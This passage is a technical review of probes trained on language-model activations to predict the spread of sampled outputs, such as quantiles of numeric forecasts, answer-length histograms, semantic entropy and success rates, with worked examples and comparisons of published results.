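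*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) gives some reason to expect a linear probe to work, because both a linear and a multilayer probe there recovered a label for how much a model's sampled answers differed in meaning. But even an accurate linear probe might be picking up the noise in the series instead of the spread of the answers. The existing samples would be enough to test this by checking whether the probe still correctly ranks series that have similar noise and length but different sampled IQRs.

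### Changing the activations

A model can contain information that it doesn't use. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) followed Pythia-6.9B through its training and found that a probe could classify subjects as singular or plural before the model's output reflected the difference. The probe learns from the labels which direction in the activations matters, and that direction need not match the fixed directions that the model's output depends on.

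Researchers therefore intervene on the activations to see whether the output changes. In an early example, described in the review *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), researchers used a probe to adjust the activations of an older type of network, which improved its subject–verb agreement. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) trained linear probes to predict a model's numerical answer, then pushed the activations along the probe's direction as the model wrote each new token. When the researchers did this in layers 14 to 19, the model wrote a larger number in 73% of cases, far more often than when they only scaled up the existing activations. This is good evidence that models use some representation of a number's size, but the experiment didn't test the spread.

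Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, show why a probe's success is not enough to establish that the model uses what the probe reads. They gave models sequences of symbols generated by a hidden state that changes at random, and trained linear probes to recover the best estimate of that state. They then copied activations from one sequence into the model's run on another. In Qwen-3-1.7B, this usually changed the model's prediction as expected. But in one setting, the probe was already accurate in the first three layers, where copying the activations did not have this effect. In OLMo-2-1B, the probe was also accurate, but the intervention failed entirely.

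Their method could be adapted to quantiles:

1. Choose two series with similar medians, one with narrowly spread answers and one with widely spread answers.
2. Run the model on the narrow series, but replace the comma's activations at one layer with those from the wide series.
3. Draw 100 answers and compare their IQR with the original.
4. Repeat the test with the smallest change that makes the probe predict the wider IQR.

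If the IQR increases in step 3, the comma's activations affect the spread. If only the first digit changes, the model probably gets its information about the later digits from the rest of the series. Step 4 is more specific because it changes only what the probe responds to. For a linear probe with weights w, the smallest change that raises its prediction by δ is

δ × w / |w|².

With two activations, weights of 3 and 4, and δ = 0.5, the changes are 0.06 and 0.08, since 3 × 0.06 + 4 × 0.08 = 0.5. If the model uses this representation, the sampled IQR should also rise by about 0.5 while the median stays roughly the same. A random change of the same size should have little effect. A multilayer probe has no such simple formula, and a small change might alter its output without affecting the language model's predictions.

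The intervention must not simply disrupt the model, because a damaged model may also give more varied answers. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) checked this for Gemma 3. The altered activations were 0.91 to 1.10 times their original length, within the normal variation between inputs. A failed intervention at one layer would be only weak evidence about other layers. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copied activations from written reasoning into runs where the model answers directly. On average, this recovered the answer for only 17% of the activations tested in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

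### Whether it matters for replacing sampling

Accurate quantiles are useful to someone who only wants to avoid drawing 100 samples, whether the model or the probe computes them. But Piskorz and colleagues argue that a probe may fail because it is a poor probe. If so, a probe may also succeed because it is well designed, even if the model doesn't represent the quantity it predicts.

The control with the raw series would also matter for practical reasons. If a small network could predict the language model's quantiles from the numbers alone, the language model would not have to run on each new series, which would save almost all of the computation the probe requires. The method could also be used with closed models, if their owners allow customers to train on sampled answers.

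A probe on activations could still have an advantage when the prompt contains words. Suppose a sentence before the series states that the sensor has become unreliable. The language model's answers may then vary more, even though the numbers are the same. A network that receives only the numbers can't respond to the sentence, but a probe on the activations might. To test this, one could sample 100 answers with and without the sentence and compare the change in their IQR with the change in the probe's prediction.

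## Probes for the spread of other outputs

The training procedure for a quantile probe would also work for outputs other than the next value of a series. Researchers have tried versions of it for an answer's length, meaning and correctness. Length is closest to the original case because it is also a number.

### The length of an answer

An answer ends when the model produces an end-of-sequence token, so random sampling can produce answers of very different lengths to the same prompt. Companies that serve many users at once would like to know the length in advance, because otherwise they may reserve too much memory for a short answer or let one long answer delay several short ones.

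Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Length Prediction*, point out that earlier length predictors typically learned from one sampled answer per prompt, as if every prompt had a single correct length. They drew 16 answers per prompt from Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B on school mathematics, programming, long documents and chat. A prompt's 16 lengths typically differed from their median by an average of 16 to 43 tokens, or about 11% to 18% of the median, depending on the model and the task. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) also found consistently high variability in two other models, with the amount depending on the task.

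Answer lengths vary far more for some prompts. Wang and colleagues drew 100 answers for each of six example prompts, and the longest answer was about two to four times as long as the median. If lengths were normally distributed with the typical deviations above, the longest of 100 would be only about 1.4 to 1.6 times the median. The length distributions for these prompts therefore have long upper tails, but six selected prompts can't show how common such tails are.

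#### A histogram as the target

The method of Wang and colleagues, called ProD, takes the last layer's activations for the last token of the prompt. A two-layer network with 512 hidden units turns them into a probability for each of K bins, which are ranges of length. In the version that keeps the spread, the target for each bin is the share of the 16 sampled lengths that fall into it. Training minimises the cross-entropy

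−(p₁ log q₁ + p₂ log q₂ + … + p_K log q_K),

where p is the measured share and q the predicted probability. For a single prompt, this is smallest when the two histograms are equal. Suppose the 16 lengths of a prompt fall into four bins:

| Length in tokens | 0–100 | 100–200 | 200–300 | 300–400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled answers | 2 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Share | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Total up to the end of the bin | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.875 | 1 |

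A network that predicts these shares has a loss of 1.21, and one that gives each bin a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 1.39.

To find a quantile, one adds up the predicted probabilities until the total reaches the level τ, then interpolates within that bin:

Q(τ) = lower edge + width × (τ − total below the bin) / probability of the bin.

With the shares above, the median is 100 + 100 × (0.5 − 0.125)/0.5 = 175 tokens, and the 0.9 quantile is 300 + 100 × (0.9 − 0.875)/0.125 = 320 tokens. Wang and colleagues calculate only the median this way, but the same formula gives any other quantile without further training.

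The second version replaces the 16 lengths with their median and trains the network to put all its probability in the median's bin. The network still outputs a histogram, but the histogram reflects uncertainty about the median, not the spread of the lengths. If the activations determined the median exactly, a well-trained network would put all its probability in a single bin, even for a prompt whose answers ranged from 50 to 800 tokens.

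An earlier method, from *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026), has a similar problem. It trains on 20-bin histograms, each built from a single observed length. The target probability falls by a factor of about 2.7 with each step away from the observed bin. The observed bin gets about 46% and its two neighbours about 17% each, whatever the prompt, except near the ends of the range. A formula sets the width of these targets, so the predictions blur the real spread.

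#### Accurate medians, untested spread

The table gives the average distance in tokens between each method's prediction and the median of 16 test answers, averaged over the four tasks.

| Method | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the training data for every prompt | 131.8 | 94.7 |
| Best earlier method (TRAIL) | 64.2 | 49.1 |
| ProD, median targets | 60.7 | 45.8 |
| ProD, histogram targets | 56.8 | 44.3 |

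TRAIL uses the same activations and, in this comparison, also learned from 16 answers per prompt. The histogram targets reduce its error by 12% for Qwen and 10% for Llama. Chat is by far the hardest task, with an error of 113.6 tokens for Qwen, compared with 30.4 on mathematics.

Wang and colleagues compare these errors with the average distance of single answers from their median, which is 42.8 tokens for Qwen. They argue that once a predictor's error falls to this level, most of the remaining error comes from random sampling. But the probes have more room for improvement than this comparison suggests, because a predictor only has to match the median of 16 answers, which varies much less than a single answer does. For normally distributed lengths, a perfect predictor's error would be roughly 30% of the average distance, or about 13 tokens for Qwen.

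All these results concern the median. Wang and colleagues don't report errors at other quantiles, the coverage of any interval, or how well the predicted histograms match new samples. Histogram targets may improve predictions of the median simply because 16 lengths carry more information than one summary of them. The test data includes 16 answers per prompt, enough to measure the average coverage of, say, a predicted 80% interval.

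#### Many samples or many prompts

The study provides evidence on how many samples a probe needs. When Wang and colleagues trained and tested the median version on one length per prompt, its error for Qwen rose from 60.7 to 80.9 tokens. Measured against the median of 16 answers, the same probe's error averages 66.2 tokens, so most of the increase came from the noisier test.

They then fixed the total number of generated answers. On long documents, the error was 57.8 with histogram targets and three answers to each of about 1,263 prompts, and 65.4 with the median version and one answer to each of 3,789 prompts. On mathematics, one answer per prompt worked best. Piskorz and colleagues didn't test whether fewer than 100 answers to more series would work as well.

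Wang and colleagues leave the histogram version out of the single-answer test because one length can't form a distribution. But a network can still learn a distribution from one length per prompt, because for prompts it can't distinguish, it learns the histogram of their combined lengths, much as a quantile probe learns combined quantiles.

### Histograms compared with quantiles

Quantiles calculated from a histogram can't cross, because the running total of the probabilities never falls. A histogram can also show a gap between two clusters, which seven quantiles may not show. It also directly gives the probability that an answer will exceed a limit such as 300 tokens.

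Its main weakness is that someone has to choose the bins before training. This is manageable for lengths, which are positive whole numbers with a known maximum. Forecasts between −10,000 and 10,000 would need two million equal-width bins to separate 0.31 from 0.32. Bins that widen with the size of the number would greatly reduce the total, but signs and values near zero would again need separate treatment.

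Wide bins exaggerate small spreads. For an older method that also uses bins, Wang and colleagues chose 13 bins and an upper limit of 3,296 tokens for Qwen's chat answers. If the bins are equally wide, each covers about 254 tokens. When all answers to a prompt have between 300 and 320 tokens, a perfect histogram puts them in the bin from 254 to 507, and interpolation gives an interquartile range of about 127 tokens, although the true one is at most 20. The values of a quantile output can be as close together as the true quantiles.

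Another difference is that the pinball loss grows with the distance between the wrong bin and the right one, while cross-entropy does not. Moving 10% of the probability to the wrong bin increases cross-entropy by the same amount whether that bin is next to the right one or ten bins away. Xie and colleagues designed their blurred targets to address this.

Neither a histogram nor a set of quantiles describes the far tail well. A histogram gives the probability of its last bin but not how the answers are distributed within it, and the quantile probe of Piskorz and colleagues predicts nothing beyond the 0.975 level. A third option is a formula for the whole distribution. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) assumes that the logarithm of the length follows a Student's t-distribution. It schedules requests partly by the average length in the worst cases,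 which would be infinite under this formula if there were no maximum length. The paper reports substantial improvements over serving requests in order of arrival and over earlier methods, which is indirect evidence that predicting the tail is useful.

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Piskorz and colleagues compared histograms with quantiles. The choice probably depends on the range of the output, and histograms suit lengths better than they suit unscaled forecasts.

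### How much is left to write

Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, used linear probes to limit how much a probe could calculate by itself. Their first probe predicts the length of an answer from the activations of all layers at the last token of the prompt. They tested it on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven datasets. In two of the datasets, which are synthetic, the model only has to count up to a number or down from it.

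On the other five datasets, the probe's error was 57% to 88% of the error of the best constant prediction. For Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics, they added two more comparisons:

| Prediction | Average error in tokens |
|---|---|
| Median length for every prompt | 58.7 |
| Regression on the prompt's length and words | 50.5 |
| Linear probe | 42.3 |
| Median of nine other answers to the same prompt | 34.8 |

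The prompt text alone accounts for half of the probe's improvement over the constant. The last row is an estimate of the error that remains because of random sampling, so the probe is fairly close to the best any method could achieve before the answer begins.

A second probe predicts the remaining length after every token of the answer. It beat a constant prediction in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, and in 13 of them it also beat a countdown from the first probe's estimate by more than one token. On the same mathematics problems, its error was 34.5 tokens, compared with 70.2 for the constant prediction and about 67 for probes trained on shuffled targets. A linear probe can't reach this accuracy by itself, so the activations must contain information about the remaining length in a simple form.

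The probe for remaining length transferred much better from ordinary text to counting tasks than the other way round. Merzouk and colleagues trained it on one dataset, tested it on another, and compared it with the best constant prediction for the new dataset. Probes trained on ordinary text beat the constant prediction in 29 of 44 cases, while those trained on counting tasks did so in 2 of 28. Merzouk and colleagues suggest that a single number in the prompt determines the length in a counting task, so a probe can rely on anything related to that number. This result and the quantile probe's poor transfer from synthetic to real series are both reasons to train on varied, real data.

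Merzouk and colleagues also added the probe's direction to the activations at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, or subtracted it, which changed the average answer length from 227 tokens to between 155 and 283. They didn't try random directions for comparison, so the effect may not be specific to the probe's direction.

Both probes predict a typical length rather than a spread, and their training data would be poorly suited to learning the upper tail. The researchers stopped generation at 1,024 tokens and excluded unfinished answers, which removed 31% to 37.5% of the answers on the dataset with the longest reasoning. A quantile probe could be trained on these answers too. If it predicts 600 tokens for an answer cut off at 1,024, the answer is longer than predicted, and the pinball loss can be used to adjust the prediction from that fact alone. A histogram could count unfinished answers in a final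 bin for lengths above 1,024.

### Answers in words

Quantiles require an order. If a model asked for a capital city answers Paris, Rome or Berlin, no answer is lower than another, and there is no point below which 5% of them lie. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, use a single number instead, which measures how the answers divide among different meanings. For each question, they sample ten answers and group those that mean the same. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, according to a language model trained to judge this, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the groups' shares of the answers, the semantic entropy is

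−(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

Semantic entropy is 0 if all ten sampled answers mean the same, 1.03 if they form groups of five, three and two, and 2.30 if all ten differ in meaning. Ten samples can't produce a higher value, even if the model has hundreds of possible answers.

The probe is linear and predicts only whether the entropy is high or low. Kossen and colleagues set the threshold between the two so that the entropies within each group are as similar as possible. They take the activations either at the end of the question, which requires no generation, or at the end of one generated answer. They found that these probes detected false answers on new tasks better than probes trained directly on correctness, but less well than sampling ten answers each time. Training doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but the entropy is also 0 for a model that always gives the same wrong answer,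 such as "Lyon" for the capital of France.

Entropy is a poor substitute for quantiles when the answers are numbers, because it ignores how far apart they are. The ten invented forecasts from 12.7 to 14.9 include eight different values, two of which appear twice, and have an entropy of 2.03. Stretching the forecasts over a range ten times as wide would not change their entropy.

*SEReDeEP* (2025) adapts the method to systems that answer from retrieved documents, and reports a loss of precision of about 10% compared with full sampling. In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) instead predict whether the answer will be correct, and one of their variants also takes activations right after the question. A probe that has seen only easy questions learns little about uncertainty, so they weakened the models with random noise or by making them unlearn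 some answers, trained probes on the weakened models, and applied these probes to the originals. This made the probes' confidence on hard questions notably better calibrated. A quantile probe trained only on series with narrowly spread answers would probably also learn little about uncertainty.

### Success rates

If each answer is either right or wrong, one probability describes the whole distribution. When a model solves a problem with probability s, the variance of its correctness is s(1 − s), which is largest at s = 0.5. Unlike quantiles or semantic entropy, s depends on the true answer, so the probe's training data must include true answers.

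Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained linear probes to predict a model's success rate on a problem from its activations before it answers. They estimated the success rates from 50 answers per problem for small Qwen models and from five for GPT-OSS-20B. On competition mathematics, the rank correlation between predicted and measured rates was 0.64 for two Qwen models. For GPT-OSS-20B, it was 0.58 with little reasoning and 0.40 with a lot. A regression on the words of the problem reached 0.47 for Qwen, and 0.42 and 0.25 for GPT-OSS-20B at the same two reasoning levels.

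Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that success becomes harder to recover from the activations as reasoning increases. But the correlation for the word-based regression fell by 0.17, almost as much as the probe's 0.18, so the measured rates may simply have become harder to predict. When the true rate is 0.5, a rate measured from five answers has a standard error of 0.22, compared with 0.07 for 50 answers. As the model solves more problems, the true rates also differ less from each other, so this noise hides more of the differences.

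A probe may also have to work after the language model changes. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) predicted success rates for versions of a model saved during its training. They estimated the true rates from 4 to 16 answers. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, a linear probe scored 0.58 and a small multilayer network that uses every prompt token scored 0.79. A network trained on the version saved after 200,000 steps still scored 0.75 on the final version. Evaluating one version this way took about three minutes, compared with 47 minutes for generating answers.

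The probe ranked inputs more reliably than it predicted their success rates. When Liu and colleagues damaged the model with random noise, the model's average success rate fell from 50% to 29%, but the probe predicted a fall from 52% to 46%. The probe's ranking score remained at 0.76. Similarly, a quantile probe used on a fine-tuned model could give intervals that still rank inputs by uncertainty but have the wrong width.

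A probe can predict one model's outputs from another model's activations. *Scout Before You Route* (2026) trains linear probes on the activations of a model with 4 billion parameters to predict whether other models will solve a problem and how long their answers will be on average. This requires sampled answers from the other models but not their activations, so in principle it could extend to closed models.
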